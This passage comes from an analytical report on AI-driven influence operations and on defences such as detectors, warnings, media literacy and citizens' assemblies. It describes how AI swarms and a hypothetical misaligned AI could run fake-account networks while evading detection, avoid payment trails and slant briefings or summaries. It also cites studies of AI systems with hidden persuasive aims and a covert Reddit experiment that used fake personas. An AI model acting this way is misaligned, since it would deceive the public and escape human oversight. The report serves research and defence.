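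This early view makes it harder to judge how dangerous the operations were. Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, but it had stopped several operations before they could build an audience. The low engagement therefore doesn't show what those operations would have achieved if Anthropic hadn't stopped them.

A developer also can't see what happens to text after it leaves the platform, so Anthropic relies on outside research to find out. Each company sees only the work done with its own model. The promoters of the fake think tank used ChatGPT for social media posts but not for the articles on its website, and the Bangladeshi operator probably took his image prompts to another company's model. Someone who runs an open model privately leaves no record with any developer. OpenAI notes that Chinese plans for such operations emphasise locally run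 Chinese models, so the most careful operators may be missing from these reports.

### The argument about AI swarms

In all these cases people set the goals and managed the work. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of operations that need far less management. It defines an AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

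Such a swarm could map a social network, pick out communities that seem receptive and join them using personas that fit in. It could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. Because the agents don't tire, they could stay in a community for years and win trust before pushing any particular view. If several apparently unrelated personas then expressed the same opinion, it would look like a consensus.

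Older detectors would struggle with this because they search for activity too similar to be independent. If the five sites in the calculation above had published at random times over a week, in different words, the timing test would have found nothing. A swarm can also vary its accounts' slang, profile pictures and posting times. It still has to push those accounts towards a common message, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest looking for groups whose views converge. But members of genuine campaigns also come to agree, and often post in bursts.

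A detector that looks for such faint patterns will wrongly flag many real people. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's million political accounts belong to a swarm, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of real users. It would flag 900 swarm accounts and 9,990 real people, or about eleven real users for each fake one. Platforms could use the results to decide where to investigate, but automatic bans would mostly remove real users.

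Schroeder and colleagues accept that no defence will stop every swarm, so they aim to make attacks more expensive. They want platforms to run publicly audited detectors continuously and train them against simulated swarms, although attackers can train their agents to imitate real grassroots movements. Optional "AI shields" would let users hide posts that probably came from a swarm, but a swarm could abuse them by reporting its opponents as fake. Clearly labelled defensive agents could answer manipulation with accurate information. A government could use the same agents against its critics, so this proposal depends on independent oversight. Stronger proof that accounts belong to people would also help, within the limits already described for personhood credentials.

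A further proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of researchers and civil society groups that would collect evidence and publish verified incident reports. Another is for governments and platforms to disrupt the market in fake engagement, for instance by refusing advertising revenue to content that swarms spread. Losing advertising revenue would not deter a misaligned AI, but it might need to buy established accounts, so closing the market for those could hinder it as much as it would hinder a state.

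The swarm argument is partly a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues distinguish documented trends from projections. The Iranian exile operation had some features of a swarm. Its agents kept long-term memory files that included lists of banned words and ways to avoid detection, and they could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but a committee approved the output. OpenAI's agents on the German wiki coordinated and adapted without such a committee, but they did not try to pass as ordinary members or persuade anyone.

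### A covert test on Reddit

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers unintentionally provided some evidence on detection. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Ho (2025) reports that the forum had 3.8 million members and that Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

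Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, as Administrata notes in its version of the 404 Media story. Shadowbanning hides an account's posts from everyone else without telling its owner. The moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers told them. By then, according to The Decoder, the accounts had posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which members award to comments that change their view.

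The filters therefore removed most of the accounts without exposing the operation or leading the moderators to the people behind it. At the same rate, someone who wanted 1,000 surviving accounts would need to open about 2,600, which is manageable for an operator who uses software to open them. Spam filters often react to an account's age or posting pattern, so the bans don't show that Reddit could recognise AI writing.

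The experiment was easier to hide than a large campaign in one respect, because its 34 accounts had few connections to find. It was also less automated than a swarm. Willison writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that people reviewed the comments before posting them.

### Who is still looking

The United States reduced its defences against foreign influence before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) lists the cuts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence shed more than 500 staff, about 30% of its workforce, between January and August 2025, then announced plans to scale back its Foreign Malign Influence Center. The FBI closed a task force that had passed information to state officials and social media companies. The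 Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect elections, lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation. The State Department closed its Global Engagement Center. Lawfare reports that Congress had failed to extend the center's funding.

Mike Moser, a former CISA election specialist who resigned after the agency froze its election work, told CNN (2026) that the country was losing "the human and technological infrastructure that protects our democracy". In *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*, DiMolfetta (2026) writes that state officials and companies were reporting less federal help three weeks before the vote.

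Platforms have also weakened their safeguards. X cut many of its trust and safety staff after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and Stratfor (2025) expected weaker moderation across the industry to make state operations easier. Outside investigators lost access to data. The Spokesman-Review reported that X had begun charging more than $40,000 a month for data that used to be free, and that Meta planned to close CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track posts. These limits skew the evidence investigators have. About 88% of the material EEAS recorded in 2025 came from X, partly because other large platforms made their data even harder to obtain.

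European governments have moved in the other direction. France has VIGINUM, and EEAS opened a hub in 2025 to turn its analysis into faster responses. EEAS also wants to use sanctions and police action against the intermediaries and service providers that keep operations running. The European Centre for Democratic Resilience coordinates early warnings between EU members. But Mako (2026) argues in *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* that the Centre lacks the mandate and technical capacity to keep testing how AI agents could run a campaign. Mako also argues that EU rules still focus on platforms' compliance and individual pieces of content, and largely miss coordination between agents.

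The American cuts probably weaken defenses against states more than defenses against a misaligned AI. Intelligence agencies can intercept a foreign ministry's messages or recruit someone inside it, but neither method works on an AI that isn't working for a government. The loss of channels between officials and companies would matter in both cases, because a platform that found something strange would have fewer officials to call.

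### Which clues an AI would leave

Suppose that a misaligned AI runs a network of fake accounts by itself, with no office, payroll or government behind it.

Similar timing and wording would be the first clues to disappear, because an AI can easily vary both. It might not do so, though, as the matching page names on the German wiki showed. Copies of one model may also repeat the same phrases, but those phrases would also appear in posts by thousands of honest people who use that model to write.

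Shared infrastructure would still help integrity teams find a campaign, although less than it does now. The AI could build each website differently, but it would still need servers, domain names and internet connections. Operators already disguise some of these. An Istanbul company that sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics regularly changed the internet addresses and cookies of about 1,000 fake accounts, and gave each account a period of normal-looking activity before using it. An AI could do the same, but each precaution would create more accounts and records that integrity teams could find.

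Registration and payment records might become more revealing when an AI runs the campaign. An AI has no money or legal identity of its own, so it would have to use free services, somebody else's money or a person willing to help. An investigator who followed a payment could reach an owner who had no idea what their agent was doing. In a state's campaign, following the payments often leads to a contractor who refuses to name the client. A campaign that used only free services would leave no payments to follow.

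Most of the small human errors would disappear. An AI fluent in German would not write "Svetofor coalition", and its posts would not follow office hours in St Petersburg. Integrity teams would also lose leaks from disgruntled employees and most tips from intelligence agencies. Tips between companies would still work, because if the AI used one company's model, another's web hosting and a third's social network, each would hold part of the evidence. The reports about the German wiki, for example, prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own sites.

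The developer's logs would still be the best evidence, as long as the model ran on the developer's servers. Any logs from a downloaded model would be on the machine that ran it, and the AI might control that machine.

Even a team that found the network might blame the wrong actor. The EEAS can often link an unattributed incident to known Russian or Chinese networks, but a new AI campaign might not resemble any earlier one. Investigators would probably look for a government or company that gained from the campaign's message, and a misaligned AI might happen to favour the same side as one of them. A government that had no part in the campaign could then face sanctions while the AI continued to run it.

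### Whether a developer would report its own model

Anthropic's threat team looks for customers who misuse Claude, bans their accounts and shares identifying details with other companies. If the model itself were slanting its answers, no customer would be at fault, and banning accounts would not help. The evidence would be spread across conversations with thousands of people, and the team would have to compare those conversations to see the pattern. Anthropic would then have to retrain or withdraw the model.

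That creates a conflict of interest, though a weaker one in the published cases, where most of the blame falls on somebody else. The developers do include some unflattering details. Anthropic reports that Claude drafted employment contracts demanding loyalty to the Central African president and to Russia, and admits that its safeguards failed in some Chinese surveillance cases. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish and describes them as the most notable and novel, so nobody can tell from them how often misuse occurs or how much the company misses.

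OpenAI had a direct stake in its June report. One of the Chinese campaigns opposed the data centres that the company needs, and a connected network of accounts falsely claimed that hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. In the report, OpenAI calls AI infrastructure a foundation of American economic growth, which is its side of an ongoing political debate. Readers could suspect that people who complain about electricity bills are repeating Chinese propaganda. To its credit, OpenAI stated that the public's concerns already existed and that the campaign had no meaningful reach, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat would have left out.

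Outsiders could check parts of that report because the posts were public and X had independently suspended a group of accounts that OpenAI linked to the operation. They can't check private conversations this way. Schroeder and colleagues want social media platforms to disclose suspicious accounts promptly and give independent researchers access to data while protecting users' privacy. If AI developers had the same duties, an outside auditor could search many users' conversations for slanted answers without relying on the company to report a fault in its own product.

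## Does media literacy protect people against AI persuasion?

Media literacy training makes people somewhat better at recognising false headlines and crude manipulation, though the gains can fade within weeks. Most of this training would do little against an AI that politely makes one relevant claim after another. Warnings look more promising. In two sets of experiments from 2026, telling people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them roughly halved its effect on their political views. But a similar warning did not clearly work in a shopping experiment, and warnings may lead people to ignore an AI that is right.

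### Four kinds of training

School courses teach pupils to judge evidence and media messages over several lessons. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that school lessons on judging health claims generally brought short-term gains in knowledge and skills. Courses for adults have less evidence behind them. One review it describes started with 1,117 articles on community health-literacy programmes, but only seven studies met its criteria.

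Lateral reading is a habit of professional fact-checkers. They leave a web page and look up the site and its claims in other sources, instead of studying the page for signs of quality. A reader who did this with the fake Armenian news site armeniadaily.am might have discovered its previous owner.

Accuracy prompts ask people to consider whether a headline is true, without teaching them anything new. They are based on the theory that people often share false stories because they are thinking about something other than accuracy.

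Inoculation is modeled on vaccination. People receive a warning that someone may try to mislead them, see weakened examples of a manipulation technique, and learn what is wrong with each example. Because the lesson is about the technique, it should also help against false claims that nobody has invented yet.

### Results against false news

*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested advice that Facebook had shown to users in 14 countries, such as to be sceptical of headlines. In the United States, 24% of people who received the advice rated a false headline as accurate, compared with 32% of those who didn't. About three weeks later, the figures were 29% and 33%.

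The tips improved Americans' discernment, the gap between their belief in true and false news, by 26.5%. About a third of that gain remained after three weeks. In a highly educated online sample in India, discernment improved by 17.5%, but the effect had disappeared by the second survey. Face-to-face interviews in a largely rural part of northern India showed no effect. Guess and colleagues also had browsing data for some of the Americans and found no measurable change in their visits to false news sites.

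The best-known inoculation trial used five 90-second cartoons about emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) first tested each cartoon separately on about 1,000 Americans. Participants watched either the cartoon or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. The cartoons improved recognition of the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, but had less effect on which posts people trusted (0.10 to 0.32) and which they said they would share (0.10 to 0.22).

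The researchers then ran two of the cartoons as YouTube advertisements, at about five cents a view. Within a day, YouTube asked some viewers which manipulation technique a headline used. They recognised it about 5% more often than similar users who hadn't seen the cartoon, slightly less than the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them. All six test headlines contained a technique, so this experiment couldn't show whether viewers had begun to see manipulation in honest headlines.

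People find it easier to recognise a trick when asked about it in a survey than to notice it unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether people could do the latter and found little benefit from training. Changing behaviour is harder still. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* combined 49 experiments with 81,155 people and estimated that training reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 standard deviations and sharing by 1.04. But Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, reported null results from advertising campaigns aimed at 967,640 Twitter users. People may say in a survey that they wouldn't share a post and then share it anyway.

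The protection fades partly because people forget what they learned. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues found in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) that reminders make it last longer. A public campaign would therefore have to keep funding reminders.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Critics argue that training may simply make people doubt everything. Suppose people believe 40% of false items and 70% of true ones before a course, and 30% and 60% afterwards. If researchers tested only false items, the course would look like a success. But discernment, the gap between the two rates, is 30 points both before and after, so people have become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false.

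Even discernment measured in points can mislead. Suppose people start by believing 90% of true items and 50% of false ones, a gap of 40 points. Growing suspicion alone could bring those figures down to 74% and 26%, which widens the gap to 48 points. Researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general tendency to say yes or no. Its measure of ability is:

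**d′ = z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed)**

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. The value of d′ stays at 0.78 in the first example and at about 1.28 in the second.

Much of the dispute concerns Bad News, an inoculation game in which players play a producer of misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a re-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found that in all but two cases the game made players more doubtful without improving their ability to tell true news from false. The paper then tested the game with Indian headlines and also found no evidence of improvement.

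Defenders of inoculation replied with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more doubtful in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the critics' re-analysis covered only eight studies. Two of the five defenders had helped create the YouTube cartoons, but their larger sample is still the better guide to inoculation as a whole. It doesn't show that every game works with every set of headlines.

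Other kinds of training give mixed results. In a Hungarian trial, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, participants believed fake political news less four weeks after the training but believed real news just as much. By contrast, *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that media literacy tips made Americans doubt both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

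Facebook's tips fall in between. On a four-point scale, they lowered belief in false headlines by 0.196 points and in mainstream ones by 0.046, about a quarter as much. Someone who sees more than about four mainstream headlines for every false one would therefore lose more belief in mainstream news than in false news in total. The tips might still be worthwhile if the false headlines did more harm. The loss of belief in mainstream headlines was also no longer detectable after three weeks.

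People are also less credulous than the campaigns assume. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news, and that they err more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Teaching people to accept good information might therefore improve their judgement more than teaching them to be more suspicious.

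### Which lessons apply to a conversation with an AI

The five techniques in the cartoons don't accurately describe how an AI persuades by making many relevant claims. If those claims are true but one-sided, the AI has used no scapegoats or false choices. An accuracy prompt wouldn't help much either, because people would correctly judge the claims to be accurate.

Lateral reading is also hard to use on an AI assistant. A typical conversation with the AI that beat champion debaters contains about 37 claims, and checking them at one minute each would take more than half an hour. Looking up the source tells users only that the assistant belongs to a well-known company, which they already know.

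The part of inoculation most likely to carry over to AI persuasion is the initial warning that someone may be trying to influence you, because it doesn't depend on the persuader lying or using a recognisable trick.

### Warning people before they talk to an AI

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning about AI systems in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot instructed to change their views, some participants read a short paragraph saying that AI systems can have motives beyond providing accurate information and "may present information in a biased or selective way".

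In the first experiment, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the shift in their views by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take reduced the shift by 3.5 points, which was not significantly different from the general warning alone. Across both experiments, warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). People's overall trust in AI did not fall significantly.

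*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar reduction in a British experiment in which 1,500 adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points when people saw no notice and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when a notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim. People who saw the instructions argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier and didn't leave early.

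A campaign that has to reveal its instructions knows what they are, but the developer of a misaligned AI may not know that it has an aim to disclose. Orchinik and Rand's general warning is more useful against a misaligned AI because it worked without identifying the AI's side. But people read it only once, immediately before talking to an unfamiliar AI. If it appeared above every chat with an assistant they used daily, they might soon stop noticing it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that repetition could weaken their own notice too.

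Their chatbot also had no information about which notice a participant had seen. A real assistant might have information about the warning on its own screen and adjust to it, for instance by conceding a few minor points to seem balanced. Neither pair of researchers tested a persuader that tried to overcome the warning.

Warnings have failed in other settings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to steer shoppers towards sponsored products. Telling people beforehand that it would promote some products, and marking those products as "Sponsored", reduced the share who chose one from about 61% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that a shopper who knows about the sponsorship can still think the product is a good choice, whereas someone who distrusts a political argument can easily keep their old opinion.

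*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) studied manipulation mixed in with useful advice. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that flattered them, favoured particular brands or slipped in things they hadn't asked for. Briefing people on these tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment a tactic appeared reduced the rate from 71.7% to 53.7%. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the briefing.

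Participants' recognition of manipulation also did not match their resistance to it in this experiment. They could flag manipulative messages, but 80% never did, and the successful warnings did not increase flagging. People flagged flattery 4% of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77% of the time. Tests that ask people to name a technique, as the YouTube trial did, may therefore be a poor measure of whether they would resist it in a conversation.

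Some evidence also supports longer training. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. They predict words, imitate good answers and pick the replies that people would reward, and so learn how a model can become biased or persuasive. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without a good reason or recommended a hotel.

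The game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If 50% of untrained people would have been persuaded, about 37% of players would have been. The estimate is imprecise, and participants knew they wouldn't lose real money. Players also scored higher on a questionnaire about their AI literacy, but those scores didn't predict who resisted, so the game may have worked through something other than the knowledge it was meant to teach. Fan and colleagues did not test how long the protection lasts.

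### When the AI is right

AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs, as GPT-4 did in a 2024 trial on conspiracy theories by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 follow-up in which such conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. But Fan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Costello's group showing that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracies.

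People who distrust AI are less persuaded by it, so they presumably benefit less from its corrections. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found that people with less trust in AI judged an AI fact-checker to be more biased. A warning halved the effect of a slanted conversation. If it did the same to an honest one, the roughly 20% reduction in conspiracy belief that GPT-4 achieved would shrink to about 10%, but nobody has tested this. Orchinik and Rand note that warnings might work differently on factual beliefs than on political opinions. They also found that trust in AI stayed stable, but this doesn't show that people could tell good arguments from bad ones.

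The game by Fan and colleagues is concerning because it made people less likely to agree to the charity's request as well as the dubious one. But among those who agreed to pay, players offered more to the charity than the comparison group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no good reason for asking ($43 against $61), which hints at better judgement.

An experiment with warnings during a conversation measured the downside more directly. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest with help from an AI that had a hidden goal in half the cases. For some participants, a second AI read the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation. The warnings reduced the manipulator's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, but also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision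 with an honest AI.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common manipulation is. If a share p of conversations is manipulative, and a bad decision costs the same in either kind, the warnings do more good than harm when:

**35.0 × p > 8.6 × (1 − p), or p > about 0.20**

On these figures, an assistant would have to be manipulative in more than one conversation in five before such warnings did more good than harm. The threshold may be lower, because one successful manipulation could do far more harm than one missed piece of good advice, and because some of the decisions counted as wrong were merely cautious. For example, when an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, people who had been warned often offered it the specific files instead.

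More specific warnings might reduce this drawback. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people doing medical decision tasks were less likely to follow an AI's incorrect suggestions when they were told the percentage of its recommendations that were wrong, rather than the percentage that were right. Similarly, PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports that checking the particular dates and numbers in a conspiracy theory tends to work better than encouraging general scepticism. For an assistant with a known slant, a specific warning would tell users which subject it is unreliable on, so that they can keep trusting it on the rest.

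## Can deliberative institutions hold out against AI manipulation?

A citizens' assembly is hard for a foreign state to capture, because outsiders can't choose its members and rival experts challenge one another's evidence. An AI might influence one more easily, because organisers have started using software to run and summarise discussions, and a slant in a shared tool or briefing paper could mislead all the members at once. Nobody has directly tested whether deliberation protects people from AI persuasion, so the case for it rests on studies of ordinary deliberation and of AI in small groups.

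### From lottery to final vote

Organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls invite people at random, then select from those who reply so that the group resembles the population in age, gender and region. Members receive briefing papers with the arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss these in small groups led by a moderator, agree on questions and put them to experts who disagree with one another. A citizens' assembly then votes, while participants in a deliberative poll complete a confidential survey that repeats the questions they answered at the start, so that researchers can measure how opinions changed.

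America in One Room, a large deliberative poll, brought registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, 2021) compared the 523 people who completed it with a control group of 844 who answered essentially the same survey without briefing or discussion.

Some opinions changed a lot, while the control group's changed very little. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Republican support for continuing to protect immigrants who had arrived illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats' average support for requiring zero-emission cars and trucks fell from 6.9 to 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the gap between the parties on expanding oil and gas production stayed about as wide as before, because Democrats turned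 further against it.

Reading the briefing papers alone probably would not have done this. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues also credited discussion, not information alone, for the changes they measured in a nationwide poll in Tanzania on natural gas revenue.

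PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants in Dallas eventually went back to their old views, although they remained more likely to take part in civic life. Such a reversal matters less for an assembly that votes at its last session, because better judgement only has to last until the vote.

### Why a state would struggle to capture an assembly

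A state can court members of parliament for years, but nobody knows who will sit in a citizens' assembly until shortly before it meets, and the members go home afterwards. Bribing a few of them would achieve little in a group of hundreds, and in a deliberative poll the briber couldn't check how they had voted. A forged document would have to get past an advisory committee whose members hold opposing views, and rival experts could expose it in front of everyone. Moderators learn to hide their own opinions, and over 90% of participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

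These protections depend on the people who run the process. Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviewed 92 studies and found that experts do influence what members recommend. The risk of undue influence was greatest when time was short, the topic was very technical, or organisers chose experts from a narrow range or without explaining how. Members who had plenty of time, competing experts and neutral moderators could question what the experts told them and reach their own judgement.

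Moderators can sway a group too. In the experiment in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, moderators who expressed their own views, even in a limited way, significantly changed participants' attitudes. In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that moderators had affected the results. Both findings make sense if moderators have little influence unless they express their views.

A foreign state would do best to corrupt an organiser, an expert or a moderator, but it would risk exposure each time it approached one. An AI wouldn't need to corrupt anyone if the organisers gave it some of this work.

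### Where an AI could enter

*Agora* (2026) cites a list of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, from helping set the agenda to writing consensus statements. Suppose the parliament debating AI inspections convenes an assembly on the subject, and its staff use an AI assistant biased against inspections.

The assistant could affect the outcome before the organisers invite anybody. If staff asked it to draft the assembly's question, it might suggest "How can inspections avoid harming innovation?" instead of "Should outside inspectors examine AI systems?" It could then leave some arguments for inspection out of the briefing papers. The advisory committee and the experts might supply those arguments, unless they had used the same assistant to prepare.

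Manipulation can also enter through summaries, which a large assembly needs because it produces more comments than anyone can read. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 written opinions from Americans and found that the models' summaries tended to under-represent minority views, though nobody had intended this. Having a second model check the summaries would not have helped much, because general-purpose models' ratings never correlated with people's ratings above 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Translation tools carry a similar risk, since a member who can't read the original can't tell when an argument has become weaker.

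Members might also expose their group to AI influence themselves, by asking an assistant about the topic in the evening. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed 116 discussion groups from an event run with American colleges. The more support members voiced for a proposal, the more their group moved towards it, and this link was slightly weaker among members who said nothing on the topic. It was stronger where speakers gave good reasons, but new information made no comparable difference. These are correlations, but if they reflect real influence, one member who repeats an assistant's well-argued case could affect the whole group.

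People may also send AI agents to deliberate in their place, as they can on the public platform described in *Habermolt* (2026). In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked mixed groups of humans and AI agents to agree on a description of an abstract shape. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they helped the humans to agree. When they made up three-quarters, the group agreed about as strongly, but on the agents' kind of description. Human-led groups used words like "rabbit", while agent-led groups listed triangles and squares. The experiment shows that agents with similar habits can redirect a group without planning to, though a description game provides little evidence about politics.

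Once the assembly has voted, everyone else learns about the result from the news or from an AI assistant. Manipulation at this stage wouldn't require access to the assembly. A slanted assistant could make the recommendations sound more hesitant than they were, and a foreign state could spread false stories about the organisers.

### The Habermas Machine and later AI mediators

In 2024, researchers led by Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* on the Habermas Machine, an AI system that looks for common ground within a group. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public debate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. Another predicts how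 each member would rank them, and the system picks a winner by counting these predicted rankings as votes. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The lead is modest, since 50% would mean no preference, but the AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. The simulated vote may explain why the system treated minorities better than the 18 summarisers did.

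A popular statement can still be wrong. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants, but only looks for agreement among people who are already informed. It could therefore find common ground among people who had all read the same slanted briefing. A slant in the drafting model would also be hard to remove by voting if all 32 drafts shared it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that an AI could manufacture consensus through persuasion, and recommends that people check AI-written text and receive several options instead of one.

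Later experiments tested AI as a moderator, using tasks in which each member holds different facts and the group must pool them to find the best option. Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this on 1,475 people in 281 groups. An AI moderator based on GPT-4o got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human moderator significantly improved the final decisions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports better results from 138 groups of three. Its AI summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate, which raised the share of groups that agreed on the best job candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%.

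This AI did not know which candidate was best, so it must have helped by improving the discussion. A moderator with that much influence could presumably also lead groups to worse decisions, for instance by nudging only the members on one side. Neither experiment tested this.

### When everyone reads the same briefing

Groups can judge better than individuals because people's mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose that 25 members vote on a question with a right answer, and that each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is:

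**P = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 13 to 25 ≈ 0.85**

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI has slanted the briefing they all read, and that a slanted briefing lowers every member's chance of being right to 40%. In that case the majority would be right only about 15% of the time. The overall chance becomes:

**0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 ≈ 0.64**

A larger assembly would hardly help. If 501 members all read the same briefing, the majority would almost always be right when it was fair and almost always wrong when it was slanted, so the overall chance of a correct decision could not rise above 70%. If each member read a different briefing, each with an independent 30% chance of being slanted, the majority would be right about 96% of the time.

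Rival experts would help even a small assembly. If they exposed the slant and undid its effect in two out of three cases, the chance of the assembly being misled would fall from 30% to 10%, and the 25 members would be right about 78% of the time. Real members also influence one another, so their mistakes are never fully independent, even after a fair briefing.

### Taiwan's assembly on false information

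In March 2024, Taiwan held a deliberative poll on how large platforms should use AI to deal with deepfakes and other false information. The Ministry of Digital Affairs describes the process in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers, received 1,760 valid replies and brought 447 people together online for an afternoon, in 44 groups of about ten. Seven experts advised on the reading material, and eight answered members' questions. Software managed speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says the AI only facilitated, and that members had to convince the others at their table before an idea could go further.

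Most proposals kept the support of over 80% of members, but support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points to 55.6%. Support for most of the other proposals also fell, so members did not simply endorse every proposal. The members were unusually educated, and 88% had a college degree or higher.

Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that July. The law allows fines of up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000) for platforms that don't remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of a government notice (Taipei Times, 2024). The Ministry of Digital Affairs detected 38,139 advertisements impersonating people in the worst week of 2024 and about 670 a week in June 2026, a 98% drop. Tang considers the problem close to solved.

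The assembly's contribution to this fall is unclear. The ministry says only that the public's views were in line with the government's draft law. DKI APCSS, a US defence institute, describes other measures from the same period, including AI detection tools and a site where the public could report scam advertisements. Comparing a typical week with the worst one also makes the fall look larger. A fake advertisement is much easier to define than a political slant, so Taiwan's success against scams doesn't show that a similar law would work against an AI assistant that leaves out information.

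### Fake people in polls and consultations

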